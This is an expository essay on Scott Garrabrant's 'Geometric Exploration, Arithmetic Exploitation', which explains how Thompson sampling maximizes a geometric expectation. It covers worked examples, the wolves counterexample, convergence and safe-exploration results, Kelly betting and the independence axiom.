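# Garrabrant's "Geometric Exploration, Arithmetic Exploitation" and agents that mix the two kinds of maximization

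## What does the post propose?

*Geometric Exploration, Arithmetic Exploitation* is a decision theory essay by Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on the theory of rational agents. He published it on the forum LessWrong on 24 November 2022. It is about how an agent should act when it does not know how the world will respond. The standard method is to take the action with the highest average result, weighted by probability. Garrabrant keeps this method within any one hypothesis about the world, but to combine results across hypotheses he multiplies instead of adding. The resulting agent follows Thompson sampling, a rule that chooses each action at random with the probability that it is the best one.

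The post is the fourth of eight in a sequence that began three days earlier. Garrabrant (2022) uses the sequence's title, *Geometric Rationality*, for a family of techniques that tend to maximize the geometric expectation, a multiplicative kind of average, of "natural features (of the world or the self)". The family includes Nash bargaining, which settles a negotiation by maximizing the product of the parties' gains; Kelly betting, which sizes bets to maximize the expected logarithm of wealth; Thompson sampling; and, "arguably", the ordinary Bayesian way of learning from evidence. Garrabrant describes the fourth post as mostly "propaganda for Thompson sampling".

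### Two kinds of average

The arithmetic expectation, E, is the familiar one: multiply each value by its probability and add the results. The geometric expectation, G, raises each value to the power of its probability and multiplies the results. For values f(x) with probabilities P(x):

E = the sum of P(x) × f(x)

G = the product of f(x)^P(x) = exp(the sum of P(x) × ln f(x))

With equal chances of 1 and 9, E is 5 and G is the square root of 1 × 9, which is 3. If the 1 becomes a 0, E drops only to 4.5, but G drops to 0. Any nonzero probability of a 0 makes G 0, however large the other values are.

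G often goes unnoticed because textbooks usually write the problem in logarithms. The second form of G is the exponential of the expected logarithm, and the exponential function always rises, so whatever maximizes one also maximizes the other.

Unlike E, G requires values that are never negative, and it depends on the zero point, the level that counts as nothing. For example, G ranks a certain 4 above an even gamble between 1 and 9, because the gamble scores 3. If 10 is added to every value, the certain option scores 14 and the gamble scores the square root of 11 × 19, about 14.5, so the ranking reverses. E ranks the gamble higher by exactly 1 in both cases.

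### The toy model

Each day, Garrabrant's agent chooses an action and the environment returns an observation. Both the actions and the observations may be partly random and may depend on everything that has happened so far. A fixed, bounded reward function, which the agent knows, assigns a number to each observation.

The agent does not know its environment, so it holds a set of hypotheses about it. Given the history and today's action, each hypothesis assigns a probability to every possible observation. For example, one hypothesis might be that a lever pays out 30% of the time. Under that hypothesis, the result of today's pull is still uncertain, and this uncertainty is separate from the agent's uncertainty about whether the hypothesis is true. The agent starts with a probability for each hypothesis, then uses Bayes' rule to raise or lower it according to how likely the hypothesis made the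 actual observations. The updated probabilities are the posterior.

The agent looks only one step ahead and tries to do well on today's reward. Garrabrant chose this mostly for simplicity, but he flags two substantial assumptions, that the agent knows what it is trying to optimize and that it gets good feedback on how well it is doing. The second assumption is false for many real decisions. For example, someone who cares about the state of the world in fifty years gets no daily score for it. Garrabrant says that ruling out preferences over the entire future is basically the same as assuming good feedback.

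### Three rules

The post compares three ways of using the posterior to choose an action. All three allow the agent to randomize, so each rule selects a probability p(a) for each action a. In all three, R(h, a) is the arithmetic average reward of action a if hypothesis h is true. The rules differ in how they combine the hypotheses.

The expected-reward rule chooses p to maximize

E over h of [ the sum over a of p(a) × R(h, a) ]

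This is ordinary maximization of the average, and it gives no reason to randomize, because a mixture of actions can never average more than the best action in it. Garrabrant labels the rule "AIXI", after a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter, but warns that the real AIXI also specifies particular starting probabilities. One commenter still objected to the label, because "XI" stands partly for the Greek letter xi, Hutter's symbol for those probabilities.

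The plurality rule throws away most of the information in R. It keeps only m(h), the action with the highest average reward under h, which Garrabrant treats as the hypothesis's vote. The rule chooses p to maximize

E over h of [ p(m(h)) ]

It maximizes the probability that the agent's action is the best one under a hypothesis drawn at random from the posterior. Again, the agent gains nothing by randomizing. For each action, the agent adds up the posterior probability of the hypotheses under which that action is best, then takes the action with the largest total.

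Thompson sampling chooses p to maximize

G over h of [ p(m(h)) ]

The only difference from the plurality rule is the first letter. The votes are the same, and so are their weights.

### Why multiplying leads to random choice

If the agent puts all its probability on one action, then p(m(h)) = 0 for every hypothesis h with a different favorite, and a single zero makes the whole product zero. So the agent must give some probability to every action that is the favorite of a hypothesis it hasn't ruled out.

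Let q(a) be the total posterior probability of the hypotheses whose favorite is a. Collecting the factors that belong to the same action turns the Thompson objective into the product of p(a)^q(a). Its logarithm is

the sum over a of q(a) × ln p(a)

and the agent has to maximize this while keeping the p(a) summing to 1. Moving a sliver of probability onto action a raises the sum at the rate q(a)/p(a). If that rate were higher for one action than for another, the agent could improve its score by shifting probability toward it. At the maximum the ratio must therefore be the same for every action with any support. Both the q(a) and the p(a) add up to 1, so the common ratio is 1, and p(a) = q(a). The logarithm curves downward, which guarantees that this is the maximum and the only one.

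The agent thus takes each action with probability equal to the posterior probability that the action is best. Garrabrant sets aside the case where two actions are tied for best under a hypothesis. Such ties can be handled by choosing in advance which action counts as best.

This matches the usual definition, which has no geometric average in it. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling* (2014) defines the algorithm as sampling actions "according to the posterior probability they are optimal" and gives "probability matching" as another name for it. The paper also describes a shortcut that makes the rule easy to compute. The agent draws one hypothesis at random from the posterior and acts for that day as if it were true, so it doesn't have to calculate q.

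### A worked example

Take three hypotheses and three actions, with these rewards:

| Hypothesis | Posterior probability | Reward of a | Reward of b | Reward of c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 0.5 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| h2 | 0.3 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| h3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Average over hypotheses | | 5 | 7 | 20 |

The expected-reward rule picks *c*, with an average reward of 20. The plurality rule picks *a*, the favorite under h1, which has the most weight. Thompson sampling picks *a* 50% of the time, *b* 30% and *c* 20%, for an average reward of 0.5 × 5 + 0.3 × 7 + 0.2 × 20 = 8.6.

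The two voting rules maximize different objectives. On the plurality objective, certainty of a scores 0.5, and the 50/30/20 mixture scores only 0.38. On the geometric objective, certainty of a scores 0, a 90/5/5 split about 0.21, an even three-way split 0.33, and the 50/30/20 mixture 0.36, the highest score any mixture can get.

If the agent trusts its posterior and cares only about today's reward, it can't do better than the expected-reward rule, which averages 20 rather than 8.6. Any reason to accept a lower average has to come from beyond that single day. Garrabrant's main reason is that a Thompson sampler keeps learning in situations where the other two rules stop.

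### Pascal's mugging

Garrabrant claims one advantage without appealing to learning. In the thought experiment Pascal's mugging, a stranger demands a small sum and promises an astronomical return. The story is almost certainly false, but an agent that maximizes averages has to multiply the tiny probability that it is true by the size of the promised return. The stranger can always promise more, so the least believable hypothesis eventually determines the agent's choice.

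Hypothesis h3 is a mild version of this. The expected-reward rule picks c once c's reward under h3 exceeds 35, even though c gives no reward under hypotheses with 80% of the probability. If that reward rises from 100 to a million, c's expected reward rises to 200,000. The plurality rule still picks a and the Thompson mixture is still 50/30/20, because both depend only on which action is best under each hypothesis.

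Garrabrant claims only "some resistance" to Pascal's mugging for the plurality rule. Thompson sampling, which uses the same votes, provides weaker resistance. If the mugger's story has a probability of one in a million, an agent using the plurality rule will never pay him as long as some other action has more support, whereas a Thompson sampler will pay in about one in a million such encounters. The toy model also rules out the most extreme muggings because its rewards are bounded, which leaves only rewards that are possible, very large and very unlikely.

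The drawback is that a Thompson sampler treats a genuine long shot the same way as a swindle. Suppose an action really has a one-in-a-million chance of yielding a billion units, and otherwise yields nothing. The action is worth 1,000 units on average, but a Thompson sampler tries it only one time in a million, so it gets an average of a thousandth of a unit from it.

Both rules also ignore when a loss is small. With c removed from the table, b is still better than a on average, 7 to 5, because b loses only 2 under h1 and gains 10 under h2. But the plurality rule picks a, and the Thompson mixture favors a over b by five to three, because neither rule accounts for b being a close second under h1.

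The plurality rule and Thompson sampling ignore the size of unlikely losses as well as unlikely gains, which is a drawback for many purposes. Suppose a risky action yields 10 under a hypothesis with 99% probability and loses 10,000 under the remaining 1%, while a safe action always yields 9. The risky action averages about −90, but the plurality rule takes it every time and Thompson sampling takes it 99 times in 100.

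### The rule before the post

Thompson sampling is much older than its geometric form. William R. Thompson introduced it in a 1933 paper about comparing two drugs while giving as few patients as possible the worse one. As Ortega and Braun (2013) summarize it in *Generalized Thompson sampling for sequential decision-making and causal inference*, he suggested giving one treatment to a proportion P of the next patients, where P is the current probability that it is better, and giving the other treatment to the remaining 1 − P. A promising drug that does poorly by chance then stays in the trial, and only a shrinking share of patients risks a worse treatment to keep it there.

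*Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (2026) credits Thompson with the first rule for adjusting a trial's randomization as results come in. It adds that technology companies rediscovered the method in the 2000s and now use it widely for online optimization, such as choosing which version of a web page to show.

Thompson offered the rule as a sensible procedure, and for a long time most people who studied it treated it as a heuristic. Ortega and Braun (2010) derived it from a general principle in *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting*. They consider a designer who has a good specialist agent for every possible environment, does not know which environment will turn up, and wants a single agent that behaves as much as possible like the right specialist. They measure the gap between the agent and the right specialist by relative entropy, the average number of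 extra bits it takes to record what happens with a code that assumes the wrong probabilities. The unique way to minimize the expected gap over all the possible environments is to draw an environment at random from the posterior and do what its specialist would do.

In a first version of the derivation, the agent treated its own past actions as evidence, so having pulled a lever counted as a sign that the lever was good. Ortega and Braun corrected this by treating actions as interventions, which the agent causes itself and so learns nothing from directly. Garrabrant's model avoids the problem because his hypotheses assign probabilities to observations but not to actions.

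The two derivations use the same mathematics. If the specialist for hypothesis h always takes m(h), the relative entropy between its behavior and the agent's is ln(1/p(m(h))). The average of this over the posterior is −ln G, where G is Garrabrant's objective, so minimizing this average maximizes G. The 2010 proof ends with a step also used in the argument above, that the sum of q(a) × ln p(a) is greatest when p equals q.

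That paper never mentions Thompson sampling. On his web page *Thompson Sampling & Bayesian Control Rule*, Ortega explains that, as far as he knows, the name only caught on in 2011, and he writes of his own rule that "this is precisely what Thompson sampling does". He also says that the rule is optimal for compressing the record of actions and observations, but not for expected utility. The 2010 paper constructs environments in which the rule takes exponentially longer to find the reward than an agent that plans for the best average outcome.

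### What the geometric form adds

The central step was published twelve years before the 2022 post, so the post contributes a clearer way to see the result rather than a new theorem. Relative entropy frames Thompson sampling as a coding problem, while G frames it as a Nash bargain in which the hypotheses divide up the probability of action. Each hypothesis has bargaining power equal to its posterior probability and receives a share proportional to that power.

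The form also shows that Thompson sampling departs from ordinary maximization in two separate ways. It reduces each hypothesis to a vote for its favorite option, and it multiplies across hypotheses. A reply in the comments under *Geometric Exploration, Arithmetic Exploitation* notes that voting alone gives the plurality rule, while multiplying alone gives something like Nash bargaining over the rewards themselves. The worked example can be run with neither change, either one alone, or both.

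| | Add across hypotheses | Multiply across hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
| Use the rewards | c always; average 20 | b 80%, c 20%; average 9.6 |
| Use only the favorites | a always; average 5 | a 50%, b 30%, c 20%; average 8.6 |

Bargaining over the rewards does better here than Thompson sampling. It never chooses a, because it can take into account how well b does under h1. In this example, Thompson sampling does worse because of the vote, which randomizing does not by itself require.

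The reply still gives a reason for keeping the vote, which is that its zero point has a fixed meaning. Adding 10 to every reward in the table should make no difference, but it moves the bargain over rewards from 80/20 to about 65/35. The Thompson mixture doesn't change, because it multiplies probabilities of action, and a probability of zero always means that the agent never takes the action.

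## Does Thompson sampling explore enough to learn, and is it safe?

Garrabrant illustrates the learning advantage of Thompson sampling with a hypothesis that correctly predicts the result of every action except one. It predicts that wolves will eat an agent that takes action a, but there are no wolves, and a is the best action.

Suppose a is a walk in the woods, which gives a reward of 10 if there are no wolves and 0 if there are. Staying at home gives 5 either way. The agent assigns probability 0.9 to the hypothesis that there are wolves and 0.1 to the true hypothesis that there are none. The walk's expected reward is 1, so the agent stays at home under the expected-reward rule. It also stays at home under the plurality rule, because that is the best action under the hypothesis with probability 0.9. Both hypotheses predict the same result for a day at home, so the posterior doesn't change,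 and the agent stays at home forever under either rule.

Under Thompson sampling, the agent walks in the woods with probability 0.1 each day. Its posterior doesn't change until it goes, so it waits an average of ten days for its first walk. That walk refutes the wolves hypothesis, and from then on the agent walks every day.

The expected-reward rule does badly here partly because the toy agent looks only one day ahead. An agent that maximizes its total reward over n days would also consider what it could learn from a trial walk. If a wolf attack reduces only that day's reward, the agent loses 5 with probability 0.9, and with probability 0.1 it gains 5 a day for all n days. The walk is worth taking when more than nine days remain, and a planning agent would take it on the first day.

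But planning ahead does not fix every bad prior. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes how AIXI, which plans ahead, can follow a poor policy forever if its prior is bad enough and the policy's true value is not too small. Its suggested remedy is to add an exploration method such as Thompson sampling.

### Exploring on a schedule

The usual repair is ε-exploration, in which the agent takes a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise follows its normal rule. If ε is 0.02 and there are two actions, the agent walks on about one day in 100 and soon finds out that there are no wolves. But it keeps acting randomly after it has learned everything it needs, so it stays at home by mistake on about one day in 100 forever. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, prove that an agent with a constant exploration rate gets within a margin of the best possible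 performance in a very wide class of environments. A designer can choose settings that make this margin as small as desired, but not zero.

It seems natural to let ε shrink, for instance to 1/t on day t. The agent then explores on only about 14 of the first million days, but it never stops exploring, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit.

Garrabrant's counterexample is a hypothesis under which the wolves come only on days that are powers of two: days 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. On all other days both hypotheses agree that the woods are safe, so walks on those days provide no evidence. On the wolf days the chances of exploring are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to only 1. The chance that the agent never explores on a wolf day is

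(1 − 1/2) × (1 − 1/4) × (1 − 1/8) × … ≈ 0.29

Even when the agent explores, the random action may be to stay at home. With two actions, the chance that it never walks on a wolf day is about 0.58. In that case the false hypothesis determines what the agent does on every wolf day. These days are rare, but Garrabrant points out that they may be the only ones that matter.

A slower schedule doesn't help, because the wolves can be rarer still. If ε shrinks to zero, it is below 1/2 on some day, below 1/4 on a later day, below 1/8 on a day after that, and so on. If the wolves come on exactly those days, the chance that the agent never explores on a wolf day is again at least 0.29. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, reject simple schedules in general environments for the same reason. The argument requires the agent to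 take such an odd hypothesis seriously, and the agent must do so if it considers every computable hypothesis and the schedule is computable.

Garrabrant wants density-zero exploration, in which the share of days spent exploring goes to zero but the agent still refutes hypotheses like these. The same problem had come up with logical inductors, algorithms that assign probabilities to mathematical statements by simulating a market of traders. A forum post, *a difficulty with density zero exploration*, pointed out that the obvious proof that exploration never stops doesn't work if the agent learns only after long delays whether it explored. The post's author later dropped the objection for cases where timely feedback arrives on some of the relevant days.

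Thompson sampling doesn't need a schedule. The hypotheses disagree only on wolf days, so there is nothing to explore on other days. On each wolf day the agent walks with probability 0.1, no matter how many days have passed, so it is certain to walk on one eventually. This can take a long time, because the wait averages ten wolf days and the tenth wolf day is day 1,024.

### Why the rule converges

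Garrabrant claims that the probability of taking the truly best action converges to 1, and sketches a proof. He assumes the true hypothesis has a positive prior probability and the best action beats every other by a fixed margin.

The sketch relies on how Bayes' rule updates the odds of a false hypothesis against the true one. After each observation, the agent multiplies these odds by the observation's probability under the false hypothesis divided by its probability under the true one. If a coin is fair but the false hypothesis gives heads a probability of 0.8, this factor is 1.6 after heads and 0.4 after tails. Its arithmetic expectation is 1, but its geometric expectation is 0.8, so the odds shrink toward zero over many tosses.

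According to the sketch, whenever the agent takes a wrong action, every hypothesis that rated that action above the best one loses weight relative to the true hypothesis, on average by at least an amount set by the margin. A hypothesis that is wrong about the best action infinitely often therefore loses all its relative weight, and the agent stops drawing it.

As written, this doesn't cover the wolves hypothesis. Staying at home is the wrong action, but the hypothesis predicts the result perfectly, so it loses no probability. The agent refutes it by taking the right action, which it does when it samples the true hypothesis.

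Suppose a hypothesis ranks a wrong action above the best one, which is really ahead by a margin d. The hypothesis must then overrate the wrong action by at least d/2 or underrate the best one by at least d/2. The agent discovers an overrated action when it draws the false hypothesis and acts on it, and an underrated one when it draws the true hypothesis. The true hypothesis's posterior never shrinks to zero, so the agent keeps getting chances to discover either error for as long as the false hypothesis has any weight. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), similarly explains that when the agent draws a good hypothesis, its rewards tend to be better than the pessimistic hypotheses predicted.

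Both assumptions matter. If the truth has no prior probability, the agent can never draw it. Without a fixed margin, the best action's lead might be only 1/t on day t. The evidence from each trial is roughly proportional to the square of the lead, and 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … has a finite sum, so a false hypothesis may survive. The agent would then keep making mistakes, though smaller and smaller ones.

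### The theorem for general environments

*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) proves a result that covers far more than the toy model. The agent's objective includes future rewards, with later ones discounted. Its hypotheses can be any countable set that includes the truth, and the environment can have hidden states, a long memory and traps. The agent draws a new hypothesis only after keeping the last one for an "effective horizon", a period long enough to contain nearly all of the discounted future.

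The expected gap between the value of the agent's policy and the value of the best policy, both measured from the agent's current position, provably goes to zero. The proof doesn't need a fixed margin between actions, because the theorem is about value, and confusing two nearly equal actions loses little value. The theorem gives no rate of convergence.

The convergence is also "in mean", which allows large mistakes to recur as long as their probability goes to zero. Leike and colleagues give an example where this happens. At every step, an agent can collect a reward of 1/2 or start a detour that gives no reward unless a better route has opened. The route never opens, but for every future date the agent has a hypothesis that it opens then, so it has to keep checking. After one step of the detour, the agent would do best to turn back, but it has committed to its current hypothesis and takes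 a second useless step. With a discount factor of 0.9, this lowers the value of its policy by at least 0.045 each time, and it happens infinitely often. Leike and colleagues expect that drawing a new hypothesis at every step, as Garrabrant's agent does, could give a stronger form of convergence under strong assumptions about discounting.

When value is measured from the agent's current position, an agent in an inescapable trap counts as optimal, because no policy could do any better from there. Regret is a stricter measure because it compares the agent's total reward with what the best policy would have earned from the beginning. To bound regret, Leike and colleagues add a recoverability condition. An agent that switches to the best policy, even after following the worst one, must do almost as well from then on as if it had followed the best policy all along, and the gap must go to zero over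 time. Under this condition and some mild ones on discounting, the agent's average regret per step goes to zero. Without recoverability, one early mistake can reduce the agent's reward on every later step.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) extends the theorem to several agents who are learning an unknown game together. The assumption that the truth has positive probability is hard to satisfy here, because each player's environment contains other players who are trying to predict that player. The paper constructs a set of strategies large enough to include the Thompson samplers themselves. The players then converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain more than a small amount by changing strategy alone.

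Adelman, Keceli and Olivares Nadal (2024), in *Thompson Sampling for Infinite-Horizon Discounted Decision Processes*, prove that the posterior probability of the true hypothesis converges to 1 and that the expected shortfall shrinks exponentially. But they allow only finitely many hypotheses, and one of their assumptions rules out traps.

### If the wolves are real

Now suppose the agent is right to give the wolves a probability of 0.9, and they are there. It still walks in the woods with probability 0.1 each day, and it learns nothing from the days it stays home. The chance that the wolves eat it within 22 days is 1 − 0.9^22, or about 90%. If it gave the wolves a probability of 0.999, it would survive for 1,000 days on average, but it would eventually go into the woods and be eaten.

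The planning agent does better. If a wolf attack ends all future rewards, then with n days left, walking every day earns 0.1 × 10n = n on average, while staying at home earns 5n. A trial walk therefore lowers the expected reward no matter how many days remain.

Cohen and colleagues argue that the problem extends beyond Thompson sampling to any agent that is guaranteed, in every computable environment, to eventually act optimally from whatever situation it has reached. They assume that the true environment has no "heaven", meaning that the agent's prospects never approach those of receiving the maximum reward forever. For any course of action, there is another computable environment that is identical so far but will give the maximum reward forever if the agent tries that course once more. An agent that stopped trying would fail in that other environment, so it must keep trying everything.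 If some of those things carry at least a fixed chance of destroying it, it will eventually be destroyed unless it loses the ability to get itself destroyed. They call this loss incapacitation because an advanced agent would have to lose most of its abilities first.

They apply a slightly weaker version of the theorem to Thompson sampling, which they classify as "weakly" asymptotically optimal, meaning that its shortfall, averaged over time, goes to zero with probability 1. The 2016 paper had left open whether it does. Either way, the theorem's conclusion holds for a Thompson sampler that considers all computable hypotheses. One of these hypotheses is that the dangerous action leads to a reward, and no observation can count against it until the agent tries the action. The agent therefore keeps a positive chance of drawing that hypothesis.

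The theorem doesn't establish how soon any of this happens, and the timing matters a lot for Thompson sampling. An agent that redraws daily and assigns a one-in-a-billion probability that jumping off a cliff is best will jump about once every 2.7 million years. If the probability is one in ten, it will jump within days. The danger comes mainly from harmful actions that the agent thinks have a moderate chance of being best, or from a great many that it thinks have a small chance.

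Cohen and colleagues conclude that it can be reasonable to stop exploring, as AIXI sometimes does when another test no longer seems worth the risk, but the agent may then stay wrong forever. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) uses a "Heaven or Hell" problem to show that an agent on its own can't always avoid both dangers. One action leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever. Nothing indicates which is which, so no rule for choosing between them can guarantee a good result.

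Both groups propose a mentor as the solution. Cohen and colleagues' agent, Mentee, explores by letting a mentor choose the action, and does so more often when it expects to learn more. In the limit, it performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers goes to zero. Plaut and colleagues' agent asks for help in unfamiliar situations. Its average regret relative to the mentor and its rate of asking both go to zero, even though some mistakes are irreversible. Both performance guarantees are relative to the mentor, so they don't ensure safety if the mentor acts unsafely.

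Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, consider an agent that has no mentor but can always decline to act. They show that if losses are unbounded, an agent that ignores how unfamiliar a situation is when deciding whether to act can have infinite expected regret from its first action. This holds even if it acts only with some constant probability, as a Thompson sampler does in the wolves example. But if every situation is far from anything familiar, no agent, however cautious, can guarantee that its average regret goes to zero.

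Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, tested the rules in a simulation. One lever gave a reward 30% of the time and the other 70%, but in "risky" worlds the better lever could also give a penalty of 1,000. In these runs, 99% of worlds were risky.

| Agent's prior probability of a risky world | Catastrophes, expected-reward rule | Catastrophes, Thompson sampling |
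|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (accurate) | 4.0% | 7.5% |
| 0.01 (badly wrong) | 65.0% | 64.5% |

Randomizing gave almost no protection against a bad prior, and with an accurate prior it led to more catastrophes. A third agent, which chose the action with the best worst case, kept the catastrophe rate at 4.0% without needing a prior for risk. But when 99% of worlds were safe, its median regret was 39.6, compared with 1.6 for Thompson sampling with an accurate prior.

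### When little time is left

Exploring is also pointless when the agent has no time to use what it learns. Garrabrant concedes at the end of his sequence that an agent in that position should just take the best option it knows.

An example from Leike and colleagues shows how long exploration can take. Suppose one lever always gives a reward of 0.99. Of 1,000 other levers, one always gives 1 and the rest give nothing, and the agent has no idea which one is good. The 0.99 lever is not the best under any hypothesis, so a Thompson sampler never pulls it. It tries about 500 of the others before it finds the good one. Over 1,000 pulls, it loses about 500 units of reward compared with always pulling the best lever, whereas an agent that always pulled the 0.99 lever would lose only 10. The Thompson sampler's total reward overtakes that agent's only after about 50,000 pulls.

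## Why choose at random instead of going all in?

Exploration gives an agent no reason to randomize when it has no time to use what it learns. Garrabrant's other reason for randomizing is fairness. An agent that goes all in on one possibility leaves nothing for the others, and he thinks they have a claim to a share.

This argument can't move an agent that maximizes averages. If action A has value V(A) and action B has value V(B), taking A with probability p and B otherwise has the value

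p × V(A) + (1 − p) × V(B)

The expected value of choosing at random between two actions is a weighted average of their values, so shifting probability toward the better action always raises it. If the actions are equally good, every mixture has the same expected value.

A product, by contrast, can favor a mix of actions. Suppose two hypotheses are equally likely. Under one, A gives a reward of 1 and B gives 0, and under the other the rewards are swapped. An agent that takes A with probability p expects a reward of p under the first hypothesis and 1 − p under the second. E is 1/2 whatever p is. G is the square root of p × (1 − p), which is 0 if the agent always takes the same action and highest, at 1/2, if it takes each action half the time. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* (2025), a step-by-step reconstruction of Garrabrant's sequence, explains that each factor is an ordinary weighted average,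 but a product of weighted averages can be highest between the extremes.

### A bet on a coin

Garrabrant imagines that he has $100 and can bet any part of it at even odds on either side of a coin he knows has a 60% chance of landing heads.

| Bet | Wealth after heads | Wealth after tails | E | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 20 on heads | 120 | 80 | 104 | about 102 |
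| 100 on heads | 200 | 0 | 120 | 0 |

If he bets x on heads, E is 100 + 0.2x, which rises until he has staked everything. G is (100 + x)^0.6 × (100 − x)^0.4, which is highest when 0.6/(100 + x) = 0.4/(100 − x). This gives x = 20, the Kelly bet.

The usual argument for Kelly betting is about long runs of bets. Someone who stakes everything ten times in a row has a 0.6% chance of ending with 102,400 dollars and otherwise ends with nothing, for an average of 619 dollars. A Kelly bettor who wins six of the ten rounds ends with 122 dollars. As the number of rounds grows, the probability that the Kelly bettor is ahead of the all-in bettor approaches 1.

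Garrabrant's own argument applies even to a single bet. Before the coin lands, he has two possible future selves, one who will see heads and one who will see tails, and he treats them as part-owners of his money in proportion to their probabilities. The heads-self bets its 60 dollars on heads and the tails-self bets its 40 dollars on tails. Forty dollars on each side cancel out, leaving a net bet of 20 on heads. On this reading, staking all 100 on heads means seizing the tails-self's money for the greater good.

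If the bookmaker pays a profit of only 95 cents on each winning dollar, separate bets are wasteful, leaving the heads-self with 117 dollars and the tails-self with 78. Garrabrant instead has the two selves strike a Nash bargain in which having no money counts as zero. They place a single bet of 17.89 dollars on heads, which still leaves the heads-self with 117 dollars but gives the tails-self 82.11.

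The bettor doesn't randomize here, because he can divide his money. Suppose instead that he had to stake all 100 dollars on one side, and chose the side by Thompson sampling. He would bet on heads 60% of the time and tails 40%, and would win 52% of his bets. His wealth would average 120 dollars after heads and 80 after tails, or 104 overall, the same as with the Kelly bet. But he would be broke 48% of the time, whereas the Kelly bettor never has less than 80 dollars.

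*Unpacking Geometric Rationality* describes Kelly betting as Thompson sampling with a stake that the agent can split. Choosing at random is a substitute for splitting, and a poor one for anyone who dislikes risk. An agent has to choose at random when the options are indivisible, as with a walk in the woods.

With proportional betting, two people's bets can also add up to the bet of one person who pools their money and averages their forecasts. Suppose a friend with 100 dollars gives tails a 90% chance, so she bets 80 on tails by the same rule. A third person, who has 200 dollars, thinks the two of them are equally likely to be right. She therefore gives tails a 65% chance and bets 60 on it, which is the net bet of the other two. If everyone went all in, the first two bets would cancel out, but she would put 200 on tails. If the coin lands heads under proportional betting, the first two bettors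 end up with 120 and 20 dollars. By Bayes' rule, the third person should now weight their forecasts in the same 6 to 1 ratio.

Standard decision theory can explain the coin bet, since someone whose utility is the logarithm of her wealth makes the same bet by maximizing expected utility. But an agent conflicts with the theory when it strictly prefers a lottery to every one of the lottery's possible outcomes.

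### The suitcase lock

A commenter on Garrabrant's post describes a suitcase with a six-digit lock. A correct guess at the combination gives a reward of 10, a wrong guess gives 1, and passing gives 9. Each of the million combinations is a separate, equally likely hypothesis. A guess therefore gives 1.000009 on average, compared with 9 for passing.

Thompson sampling always guesses, because passing is not the best action under any hypothesis. The commenter also describes a variant where an agent that passes can enter a guess and see whether it was right, for a reward of 9 either way. Guessing then provides no extra information, but Thompson sampling still never passes.

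The plurality rule also guesses, so multiplying isn't the cause of the fault. In his reply, Garrabrant says that a designer doesn't have to introduce the vote and the geometric average in the same place. He defends the combination because it has good long-run guarantees. That supports its exploration, but it doesn't help an agent facing the lock.

An agent that let the hypotheses bargain directly over expected rewards would pass. Passing gives 9 under every hypothesis, so its G is exactly 9. No mixture of guessing and passing can have a higher G, because G never exceeds E and no mixture has an E above 9. Any chance of guessing would lower G. The commenter points out that treating the combination as a chance event inside a single hypothesis also gives the right answer, but then the agent's behavior depends on what it counts as one hypothesis.

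### The price of bargaining over rewards

The dependence of direct bargaining on the zero point can be strong enough to end randomizing altogether. Take two hypotheses with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, each of which assigns a reward of 1 to its own action and 0 to the other. Now add a constant k to all the rewards. The agent takes the first action with the probability p that maximizes

0.6 × ln(p + k) + 0.4 × ln(1 − p + k)

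Setting the derivative to zero gives p = 0.6 + 0.2k. The agent mixes 60/40 when k = 0 and 80/20 when k = 1, and it always takes the first action when k is 2 or more. With k = −0.4, so that a reward of 0.4 counts as zero, it mixes 52/48.

Adding the constant doesn't change how much better one action is than another under either hypothesis, but it moves the agent from nearly even mixing to going all in. This happens because the logarithm is close to a straight line over a short interval far from zero. If all the rewards are large compared with the differences between them, maximizing their product is nearly the same as maximizing their sum.

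When people bargain, the zero point is what each of them would get without a deal, but a hypothesis about the world has no such fallback. Garrabrant (2022), in *Utilitarianism Meets Egalitarianism*, suggests that for people the zero should be something like a default world that everybody could have at the same time, though he leaves open how to find it. Thompson sampling avoids the question by multiplying influence over the action instead of reward. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* lists as an open question why an agent should maximize influence. In the suitcase example, maximizing influence instead of reward loses the agent almost 8 units out of 9.

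### Alice, Bob and the independence axiom

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences satisfy four axioms acts as if it were maximizing the arithmetic expectation of some utility function. Such an agent never strictly prefers a lottery to all of its outcomes. Garrabrant therefore has to reject an axiom. He rejects independence, which requires that if an agent prefers B to A, it also prefers a lottery between C and B to one between C and A, when the chance of C is the same in both.

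Garrabrant's example is a married couple choosing where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta, but Bob has a stronger preference for Boston, so they would choose Boston. But Bob has an 80% chance of a job offer in California, where he would much rather live than in either city. Alice likes California about as much as Boston. They agree to move to California if he gets the offer. If he doesn't, they will move to Atlanta, because the plan as a whole already favors Bob so much.

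Garrabrant gives no numbers, so suppose California is worth 10 to Bob and 4 to Alice, and that the two have equal weight.

| Plan | Bob | Alice | Sum | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 1 | 6 | 7 | 2.45 |
| Boston | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4.00 |
| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 8.2 | 4.4 | 12.6 | 6.01 |
| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 8.8 | 4.0 | 12.8 | 5.93 |

Boston has a higher sum than Atlanta in both comparisons, as the axiom requires. Boston also has the higher G when the two cities are compared on their own, but Atlanta has the higher G when each is the fallback. This reversal also depends on the zero point. If every outcome were worth 6 more to both of them, Boston would have the higher G in both cases.

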